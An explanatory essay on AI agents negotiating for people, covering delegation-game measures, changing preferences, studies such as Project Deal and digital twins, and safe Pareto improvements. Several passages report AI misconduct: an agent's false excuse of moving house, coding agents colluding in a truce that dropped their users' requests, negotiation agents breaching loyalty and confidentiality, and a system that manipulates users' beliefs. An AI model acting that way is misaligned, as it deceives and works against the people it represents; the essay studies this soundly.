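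Ada may therefore get better results, by her own standards, from a delegate that doesn't quite share her preferences. An agent on one of Merzoni's target contracts values the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma at 3, 0, 3 and 1, while Ada values them at 3, 0, 5 and 1. Its alignment with her is only about 0.81, yet if Ben has sent a similar agent and both contracts are visible, it can get her 3 instead of 1. Sourbut and colleagues' model doesn't cover this kind of advantage because it leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of delegate.

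Even adding perfect cooperation to perfect fidelity and capability leaves a gap. The result is then Pareto optimal for the principals, but many outcomes can be, and the delegates may not choose the one with the highest total. Suppose there are two deals:

| | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben | Total | Total if Ada's delegate doubles her values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal deal | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Lopsided deal | 10 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

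Doubling every value leaves Ada's preferences the same, so her delegate's alignment is still 1. But delegates that maximise their own total now choose the lopsided deal, and Ben gets 1 instead of 6. Standardising removes the scale of the values, so the alignment measure can't detect the doubling. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfectly faithful, capable and cooperative delegates maximise their principals' total if every delegate has rescaled its principal's values by the same factor.

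The weights might come from the principals' instructions or from the rate at which the delegates can exchange one good for another, and Sourbut and colleagues note that neither is necessarily fair. If the delegates add up what their principals report, each principal has a reason to exaggerate, much as Ada gained in the car sale by overstating her minimum price.

### Simulations, and what data can show

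Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' average payoff rose with all four measures. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' payoff even when the delegates did well on the other measures. The same pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit became looser. In another 100,000 simulated games, some principals still lost out when their delegates were aligned and cooperative, because the weights were uneven.

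They also used 100 random games of various sizes to test how well an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. The observer can estimate alignment by comparing the delegate's payoffs with the principal's on the sampled outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing what the delegate could have got instead, and a delegate of fixed ability may never produce those outcomes. The observer also has to see the delegates acting both alone and together to tell individual skill from collective skill.

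This advantage depends on the data containing both sets of payoffs. In practice Ben sees a price but not the payoff that Ada or her delegate assigns to it, and a language model contains no list of payoffs to read out. Estimating a real delegate's alignment would first require working out its payoffs, which may be the harder problem.

Dube's theorem about misleading one's own delegate also provides a test of fidelity that doesn't require knowing the delegate's own values. If Ada could gain nothing by lying to her delegate, it is already choosing the best action for her among those her descriptions could lead it to take. A delegate that did the same thing whatever she told it would also pass, so passing doesn't prove that a delegate is useful. Calculating the possible gain from lying exactly is impractical for a delegate that takes free-form instructions, but a tester can estimate it by trying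 many descriptions. The estimate applies to one version of the delegate. Dube shows that it can remain valid through small updates if somebody tracks how much the delegate's behaviour has changed, but if the provider changes the model without telling the user, the user has no guarantee.

### Wishes that are vague, inconsistent or changing

In delegation games, each person has exactly one delegate and makes no moves of their own, so the model doesn't cover a family sharing a delegate or Ada overriding hers. Averaging the principals' payoffs also assumes that a point for Ada is worth as much as a point for Ben. The most important assumption for fidelity is that each person has settled preferences that numbers can represent.

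*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people had preferences they didn't think to mention and changed their minds partway through a task. Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates websites for its users, filled such gaps with whatever assumption was easiest. When it looked up admission prices at an aquarium in Seattle, it assumed that the user lived outside Washington State, because claiming residency required ticking a box. At a children's museum in the same city, whose website listed all prices on one page, it assumed that the user lived in the state. Neither assumption contradicted anything the user had said, but a more faithful delegate would have asked, or at least stated its assumption.

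Faithfulness is harder to measure when a person's wishes are inconsistent. Suppose Ada would rather have a bicycle than $300, $300 rather than a favour from a neighbour, and the favour rather than the bicycle. No set of numbers fits those choices, so her delegate's alignment with her is undefined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that such cases are not just noise around a hidden true ranking. People construct many of their preferences when they have to choose, and may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale.

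One practical approach is to judge a delegate against the person's own consistency. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of more than 1,000 real people, built from interviews and surveys. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later. If Ada repeated 80% of her answers and her simulation matched 68% of her answers, its score would be 68/80, or 85%. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives the same figure for interview-based simulations on a large American social survey. This standard is fairer than perfect agreement, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers should bind her, and answering a survey is different from negotiating.

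Ada could also test the delegate herself. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants compared their own answers with those of agents built from their views. Some thought the agent badly misrepresented them, while others thought it put their views better than they could. Some agents improved only after participants added much more detail, which risked fitting the agents to the test questions rather than to the person. Ada's approval is useful evidence, but she might approve of a delegate because it writes persuasively, even if it misrepresents her.

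Ada's wishes can also change after her delegate has bound her to an agreement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Similarly, if Ada's delegate committed her to ten years of writing for Ben's magazine, it could be perfectly faithful when it signed and still serve her badly for years if her wishes later changed.

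Serving her current wishes instead creates a different danger, because a delegate can influence them. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user's original self rates the first exposure at −100, but the converted self rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will convert the user. They compare eight answers to the question of whose wishes count, and find faults in all of them:

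| Wishes the delegate serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | It may change the person in any way that leaves them content |
| Those the person had at the start | It holds the person to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without it | It can't help the person do better than that, and may still influence them |
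| Those at each moment, without changing how they develop | Often it can do little or nothing |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | It plans badly and may still manipulate the person |
| One set that somebody judges to be correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| All those the person might come to have, each of which must be at least as well satisfied as if it did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

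A workable rule for a delegate that makes binding deals is to follow Ada's latest instructions until it signs. After that, her new wishes can guide only what the deal leaves open, because Ben has relied on the rest. The rule therefore risks holding her to wishes she has outgrown since the delegate signed. That risk is small for a car sale that takes an afternoon but serious for a ten-year promise.

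### Who needs fidelity

Ben needs Ada's delegate to control the move, whether or not it shares her preferences. If its code commits it to cooperating and she can't override it, Ben gets his payoff of 3, even if the delegate's preferences are exactly the opposite of hers (an alignment of 0). A delegate with an alignment of 1 but no such commitment will defect, and Ben's payoff will be at most 1. A high fidelity score therefore doesn't reassure Ben. Nor does proof of control reassure Ada, because a delegate that controls the move may still have preferences opposite to hers.

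Ada needs the delegate to act as she would want, and agreement on which outcomes are best covers only part of that. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes a standard from American agency law, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. It sets out five duties:

- loyalty, which includes never accepting terms worse than the principal's limit
- obedience, which means asking before going beyond the authority given
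- confidentiality about the principal's limit, weaknesses and private facts
- candour about facts and offers
- diligence in pursuing the remedies available

A tester can check from a record of the negotiation whether the delegate met these duties, without knowing how Ada would rank every possible deal, so the duties still apply when her wishes are too vague or inconsistent to measure. She may not know what a favour from a neighbour is worth to her, but she can say that she won't take less than $6,000 and doesn't want Ben to know that.

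A delegate that reaches a deal may still have breached these duties. Across the 17 language models that Liu tested, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. When a simulated principal tightened the limit partway through the talks, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

The more decisions Ada hands over, the more faithful her delegate needs to be. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating to an imperfectly aligned agent can be rational in a particular setting if the agent knows more or can reach better options than its principal. Suppose Ada could sell her car for $7,000 herself, while a delegate would get $7,300 but steer $100 to its developer. She would still be $200 better off with the delegate. If she let it make every decision in her life, she couldn't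 count on its advantages outweighing its faults every time, and the paper concludes that delegation on that scale requires near-perfect alignment.

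## What happens when AI agents bargain for people

In several experiments, AI agents bargained for people or answered in their place. The results show how well these delegates serve the people they represent, and how little those people may notice when a delegate serves them badly.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging system, without consulting anyone. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

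Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees didn't know that the models varied or which market was real. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

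Some of the agents' mistakes came from knowing too little about the people they represented. One judged an employee's taste well but bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had it. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and falsely claimed to have been busy moving house.

Many items sold in more than one version of the market, so Anthropic could compare what each model got for the same item. Sellers with a Haiku agent received $2.68 less on average than sellers with an Opus agent, and buyers with a Haiku agent paid $2.45 more. These are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also made about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that Opus may also have found better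 opportunities, in which case the price estimates overstate the difference in bargaining skill.

The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference between the models. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market.

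A split of 17 to 11 could easily happen by chance. But with only 28 people, the survey could have missed a modest preference, since at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result suggests that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they were represented, because the prices showed a clear difference and the ratings didn't, but it doesn't prove that people can't tell good representation from bad.

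Ada would have even less evidence than the employees, who saw the results of four markets, because she would see only one price. Suppose her delegate sells her car for $6,800 when a better one would have got $7,000. The price is still $800 above her minimum, so she may be pleased. She can't tell from it whether the delegate bargained badly or steered $200 to its developer. Under the four measures used for delegation games, bargaining badly would be a failure of capability, and steering money to the developer would be a failure of alignment.

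The market was also an easy test. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, they traded with colleagues, and nobody had much reason to cheat. Even so, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### How much the instructions matter

Some employees told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

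Imas, Lee and Misra found in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) that instructions mattered a great deal. They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for AI agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

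Participants earned a bonus equal to the average of their two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. If someone's selling agent got $21,000 and their buying agent paid $20,000, the gains were $3,000 and $2,000, and the bonus was $2.50. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in the results couldn't come from differences in what people wanted.

The agents' results still varied at least as much as those of people bargaining in person, for whom an even split was the most common outcome. Bronevetsky (2026), who organised a talk by Imas on the experiment, noted that 73% of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. Differences between the prompts explained 63% of it, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained 17% (the two overlap). A gender gap appeared both when people bargained themselves and when their agents did, but in opposite directions.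 Switching AI models made little difference.

Imas and his co-authors call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Someone who lacks it can do badly even when their delegate follows instructions, and a better model may not solve this problem.

Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and this one. The interviews may explain part of the difference, because Claude's questions drew out what the employees' agents needed to know, whereas participants in the car experiment had to think of everything themselves. Anthropic also looked only at whether the instructions were aggressive, and other features may matter more. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between AI negotiators in which behaviour associated with warmth correlated with reaching more deals and getting more from them. Dominance correlated with longer conversations, which more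 often ended without a deal.

This is already a practical matter for businesses. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers.

### Giving up the last word

Ada could try to protect herself by approving every offer before her agent makes it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how people fare with different amounts of control. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

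- an adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore
- a coach commented on a move that the player had drafted
- a delegate chose the move and made it, and the player couldn't veto it

Players could also ignore the help and move for themselves on any turn.

In an earlier experiment without AI, groups had captured an average of 53.7% of the largest gain available to them. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. But after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, even the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant. Another reason to suspect some luck is that the groups with delegates did slightly better than simulated groups made up only of the AI agents, which captured 59.5%.

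The researchers think people gave up part of the benefit when they made the final decision. The AI proposed more valuable trades than the players did, but players with an adviser or coach often went back to cautious, even swaps. Time pressure probably contributed, because the AI took about ten of the sixty seconds allowed for a turn.

The players nevertheless preferred to keep control. When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, and 21% no AI at all. Using the delegate meant giving up control of a single turn in a game with small stakes. If most people dislike even that, they may be reluctant to send a delegate that binds them to a sale, however much the counterpart would value it.

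Their reluctance may not be a mistake. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), a commentary, describes an Anthropic test in which three coding agents worked on the same software for users whose instructions conflicted. The agents agreed on a truce, and two of them dropped what their users had asked for. The test shows that agents can cooperate by giving up what their principals want, and a principal without a veto can't object until it is too late. Anthropic set up the conflict deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often this happens.

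### Standing in for a particular person

Ada's delegate has to guess whatever she leaves out of her instructions. Research on digital twins, which are language models meant to answer as a particular person would, gives some idea of how good those guesses are.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 people with their AI twins across 19 studies. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and economic choices. The person and the twin then answered the same new questions, on subjects from privacy to hiring, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

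The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

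| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model, with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model, with all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers. Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers made it barely more accurate than giving it demographic facts such as age, income and religion, though it did help the model tell people apart slightly better. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave with no information about anyone than to those of the people they were imitating.

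A delegate can be accurate on average and still bargain badly for individuals if its guesses don't correlate with what each person wants. Suppose five people are selling similar cars, and their minimum prices are $6,000, $6,250, $6,500, $6,750 and $7,000. A delegate that assumes $6,500 for everyone is wrong by only $300 on average. But it would accept $6,600 for the last seller, who wanted at least $7,000, and turn down $6,400 for the first, who would have gladly taken it. Ada can prevent this mistake by stating her minimum, but her delegate would still have to guess at the wishes she hasn't thought to mention.

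The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers were more likely than their human counterparts' to describe people as fair and trustworthy, and tended to show more knowledge and stricter reasoning. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A delegate with the same biases might be too trusting for a suspicious principal, and would serve some groups worse than others.

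These results are much less encouraging than the 85% that interview-based simulations scored when researchers judged them against people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues point out that such tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which the models may have seen in training. Their own twins showed a strong tendency to stick with the preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency.

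Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version reached a correlation above 0.232. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, most models likewise stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. The best was GPT-4, released in 2023. Today's models are much more capable and may make better twins, but low average error alone wouldn't show that.

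Researchers in an older line of work judge a representative by the result it brings about. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that a representative doesn't have to use the same words as the person, as long as the group reaches an equally good decision. They tested this with data from British participants who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

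The researchers trained language models to write the criticism in a person's place. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model agreed with the draft and added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave. Without the training, a model of the same size doubted that there should be a wealth tax at all.

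When trained models replaced one person or the whole group, a second AI model estimated that the final statements were about as acceptable to the people replaced as the original statements. Nobody asked the participants themselves. The models came from a family released in 2022, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The measured effect of a poor substitute depended on how the researchers evaluated the result. When an untrained model replaced one person, they estimated that the final statement was clearly less acceptable to that person. But when they had another AI model compare the final statements directly, the results showed little difference between good and poor substitutes for a single person. The researchers think this is probably because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. A bad representative may therefore pass this kind of test if the group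 would have ignored the person anyway. In a sale between two people, a delegate's mistake directly affects the price because there is no larger group to reduce its effect.

### Deciding in advance

Acting through an agent can also change how people choose to behave. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people were more cooperative when programming self-driving cars than when driving themselves. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports 1,225 volunteers. The researchers attribute the difference to short-term selfish rewards being less prominent in people's minds when they are writing a program.

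*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes another of de Melo's experiments, in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a program. They behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. So the machine may not be essential, and deciding before the temptation arises may be enough.

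Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation with a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. Groups that played for themselves reached the target 8 times out of 12. Groups that chose from a set of ready-made agents succeeded 13 times out of 15, and groups that customised their own agents 7 times out of 8. These results are only suggestive because there were so few groups. With two more successes, the groups that played for themselves would have nearly matched the success rates of the others.

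A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. People with agents filled in a table that set how much to give in response to what the others had given, and couldn't change it during the game. Their agents gave something in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, only about half the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91% of groups without them. People playing for themselves could adjust as they saw the fund grow, whereas the agents often gave too much or too little.

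After the first game, the researchers surprised participants with a second one. People whose groups had failed with agents reprogrammed the agents to give more, while groups that had failed without agents tended to contribute even less. The researchers suggest that people with agents may have seen the failure as a mistake rather than a betrayal.

Bargaining experiments have had the opposite result. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several in which people who designed agents for negotiation or trade made them more selfish than people usually are in person. Selling a car is more like these experiments than like contributing to a common fund, so Ada may well program her delegate to bargain harder than she would herself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

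Ben may also change his behaviour, treating Ada's delegate better if he knows that it is acting for her. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants were more generous to a machine, and more inclined to return its favours, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings.

Where delegation did increase cooperation, Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe the agents as commitment devices, but people make this commitment to themselves. It makes Ada more likely to stick to a generous plan if she has one, but it gives Ben no way to find out whether she does.

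### Delegates that nobody inspected

No counterpart in these studies inspected a delegate before dealing with it. The agents in Project Deal saw each other's messages but not each other's instructions. Zhu and colleagues hid from players whether the others were using AI at all. The experiments in which language models read each other's programs did involve inspection, but those programs did not represent people.

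Terrucha and colleagues came closest to testing inspectable delegates. Before the second game, people with agents could see how the others had programmed theirs for the first. But everyone could then reprogram their agent, so people couldn't see the instructions they were about to face. Everyone with an agent saw the old programs, so there was no comparison group to show what difference this made. The researchers suggest that seeing the programs might make people more forgiving, because most agents that gave little were programmed to give more if others did.

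The cooperation in these experiments therefore isn't evidence for the kind that program equilibrium describes, in which each side cooperates because of what it has read. The experiments also don't show how much an inspection would raise Ben's confidence that Ada's delegate controls her move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he needs to think this is more than one-third likely, and nobody has measured how people or their agents would estimate that likelihood.

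Inspection might also change the instructions people write. Zhu and colleagues found that access to delegates raised the gains of players who weren't using them by 21.6%, but in that game nobody could inspect how a delegate would bargain. If Ada knows that Ben will read her instructions, she might write a fairer rule to win his trust, or a tougher one to make him give way. The used-car experiment could test this by keeping the instructions sealed for half the pairs and letting each agent in the other half read its counterpart's final instructions before making an offer.

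## Whether safe Pareto improvements work for human principals

Delegates can fail to agree even when they are readable and their commitments are binding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know they would defect without a deal, so both recognise mutual cooperation as an improvement. In many other games, nobody knows what would happen without a deal, and each side may expect the outcome to favour it. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The players can therefore accept it without agreeing on what the original outcome would have been.

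### Disagreement about the default

Suppose Ada and Ben belong to the same studio and both want it on Saturday. Each sends a delegate, which can insist (Dare) or give way (Swerve). If both dare, the owner cancels both memberships. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In each pair of payoffs, Ada's comes first.

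| | Ben's delegate dares | Ben's delegate swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's delegate dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Ada's delegate swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Ada and Ben could toss a coin for the studio. Each would then average 3, and nobody would lose a membership. But if Ada thinks Ben's delegate would swerve, she expects 5 and turns the coin toss down. Ben may be just as confident. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses these payoffs and points out that both players have a reason to claim such confidence even if they don't feel it, because if one player is sure to dare, the other should give way. The folk theorem for program equilibrium doesn't settle the matter, because it allows many other deals besides the coin toss.

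Being able to commit can make things worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns that two AI systems could lock in incompatible demands if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, as in Schelling's example of bargainers whose letters cross in the post.

### Changing the instructions

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert, and trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do what is best for the country. Sending an army is better than sending only the country's leader, whatever the other side does, because a country with an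 army can invade one without. If both countries send armies to claim the desert, they go to war.

The parliaments can do better by changing what they tell the commissions. Each forbids its commission to raise an army and tells it to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions now face a choice with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, they now make two unarmed claims, which does no harm. If one would have given way, it still does, and the other country still gets the desert.

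Each parliament makes its new instruction depend on the other's, because otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be the result of a program equilibrium, as long as the default gives every player at least their floor. In their setting, both sides must be able to see the instructions, the instructions must bind the representatives, and the representatives must have no conflicting interests of their own.

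The argument that nobody loses rests on two assumptions about how representatives play:

1. They never choose a dominated move, and taking such a move out of the game doesn't change what they do.
2. They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their moves can be paired up so that each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in this way.

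Neither assumption specifies how anyone plays a particular game. This is appealing because Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, regard choosing among several equilibria as "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". The paper also considers an outsider who decides which game others will play. Someone running an arena for delegates could use the same reasoning to compare two sets of rules.

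The first assumption is plausible only if the representatives can't make further commitments and won't play the game repeatedly. If Ada and Ben will share the studio for years, Ben's delegate might accept a bad weekend now in return for a good one later.

### The Chicken example worked through

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give one player a third move, Concede. Suppose Ben can give up the studio for the whole weekend. Ada could then take a job worth 8 to her, whether her delegate dared or swerved, and Ben would get 0. Swerving gets him at least 1, so Concede is dominated and his delegate would never choose it by default. Yet the total payoff from Concede is 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6.

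To share that total, Ada and Ben agree to have their delegates play a token game. Each delegate still names Dare or Swerve, but the names have no effect by themselves. A binding agreement made beforehand sets what Ada and Ben will then do in the studio and who will pay whom. They choose the terms so that every default payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5.

| What the delegates name | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What Ada and Ben do |
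|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real clash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Ada's dares, Ben's swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Ben concedes and Ada pays him 3 |
| Ada's swerves, Ben's dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Ben concedes and Ada pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Ben concedes and Ada pays him 4 |

The payments divide the 8 that Ada earns when Ben concedes. The lottery gives each of them an average of (5/12 × −9) + (7/12 × 3) = −2. Neither of them is worse off in any row, so it doesn't matter that they disagree about which row they would have ended up in. For example, Ada still gets 5 if she was right to expect it.

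The token game keeps some chance of a clash, even though Ben could concede and they could take 4 each. If two daring delegates got 4 each, daring would always be better than swerving (4 instead of 3 against a delegate that dares, and 5 instead of 4 against one that swerves). Both would then dare, and a player who would have had 5 by default would get 4. The −2 keeps the delegates' choices the same. A delegate that dares instead of swerving risks losing 10 to gain 2 in the original game and losing 5 to gain 1 in the token game, so daring is worthwhile at the same odds in both.

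### A delegate that misjudges money

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer payoffs to each other without loss, without limit and at a constant rate. People transfer money instead, so a delegate has to estimate what money is worth to its principal.

In the row where Ben's delegate dares and Ada's swerves, Ben would by default have had the studio, which is worth 5 to him. Under the agreement he stays away and receives a payment that his delegate values at 5. He gains nothing even by the delegate's estimate, so he is worse off if the delegate has overestimated what the payment is worth to him. If money is worth 10% less to Ben than his delegate believes, he gets 4.5 instead of 5.

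Let *k* be what a unit of money is really worth to Ben, as a fraction of what his delegate thinks it is worth.

| What the delegates name | Ben's default payoff | His real payoff under the agreement | He is no worse off if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 | −2 | always |
| Ada's dares, Ben's swerves | 1 | 3*k* | *k* is at least 1/3 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 4*k* | *k* is at least 3/4 |
| Ada's swerves, Ben's dares | 5 | 5*k* | *k* is at least 1 |

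The guarantee therefore fails first in the case where Ben would have won. Ada runs a similar risk. When she would have had 5 by default, she now earns 8 from the job and pays 3. If her delegate overestimated the job's value and it is really worth 7, she is left with 4 instead of 5.

Ben's delegate could agree with him perfectly about the four original outcomes, and so score high on the alignment measure, but still misjudge how much he values money, because no money changes hands in any of those outcomes. The value of each dollar can also depend on the size of the payment. Someone who is short of rent may care a great deal about the first $500 and much less about the next $500. A tax or a bank fee has the same effect as a low *k*.

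Ada and Ben could instead choose an SPI with some slack, such as adding 1 to every default payoff, so that (1, 5) becomes (2, 6) and (3, 3) becomes (4, 4). The token game still has the right structure, and no outcome needs a total above 8. Ben now receives 6 instead of 5, so he is no worse off as long as *k* is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. But if both delegates dare, each principal now loses 8 instead of 2, because the lottery has to make a real clash much more likely. With 0.75*v* + 1.75, the slack is 0.5 and each principal loses 5 if both delegates dare. A principal who doubts their delegate's estimates can choose more slack as a margin for error, but will have less protection from a clash.

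This kind of slack isn't always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if a default outcome already has the highest total payoff the players can reach, an SPI that uses payments must leave every player's payoff there unchanged.

The desert example requires much less of a representative. Each parliament needs to be sure that two unarmed claims are better for it than a war, and that getting or losing the desert is no worse without an army, but it doesn't need to put a price on anything. For a person whose delegate understands them imperfectly, an SPI that only replaces a disaster is safer than one that turns every outcome into a payment.

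### Whether delegates play the token game the same way

Even with perfect estimates of what everything is worth, the guarantee fails if the delegates behave differently in the token game. Suppose both delegates would have swerved by default, giving each principal 3. If the token game seems less dangerous to them and they both dare instead, each principal gets −2.

Language models often play games with the same structure differently. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which four models played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time, even with rescaled payoffs. When the moves were called Circle and Square, all four models mixed the two moves erratically. Each model had only four to six runs under each condition,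 but the change was large. Steady cooperation also breaks the first assumption, because cooperating is a dominated move.

In theory, rescaling the payoffs of a game should not change how players act. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling changed how often five widely used commercial models cooperated, and that the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt. Rescaling also changes people's behavior, though usually only modestly.

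In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models inferred an opponent's strategy about equally well whether the moves were labelled A and B, B and A, or Z and Y, but they tended to favour particular letters when choosing a move. Putting the model's own belief about its opponent into the prompt removed much of this bias.

In the studio example, the delegates' behaviour can change quite a lot before the agreement leaves their principals worse off on average. If each delegate dares independently with probability *q*, each principal's expected payoff is 3 − 12*q*² in the original game and 4 − 6*q*² in the token game. In the equilibrium where both delegates randomise, *q* is 1/6, which gives about 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the token game. The delegates would have to dare about 47% of the time in the token game, instead of 17%, before their principals did worse on average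 than in the original. So the agreement could still be worth making on average when the second assumption is only roughly true, but it would no longer be safe in the sense that made it acceptable to people who disagree about the default.

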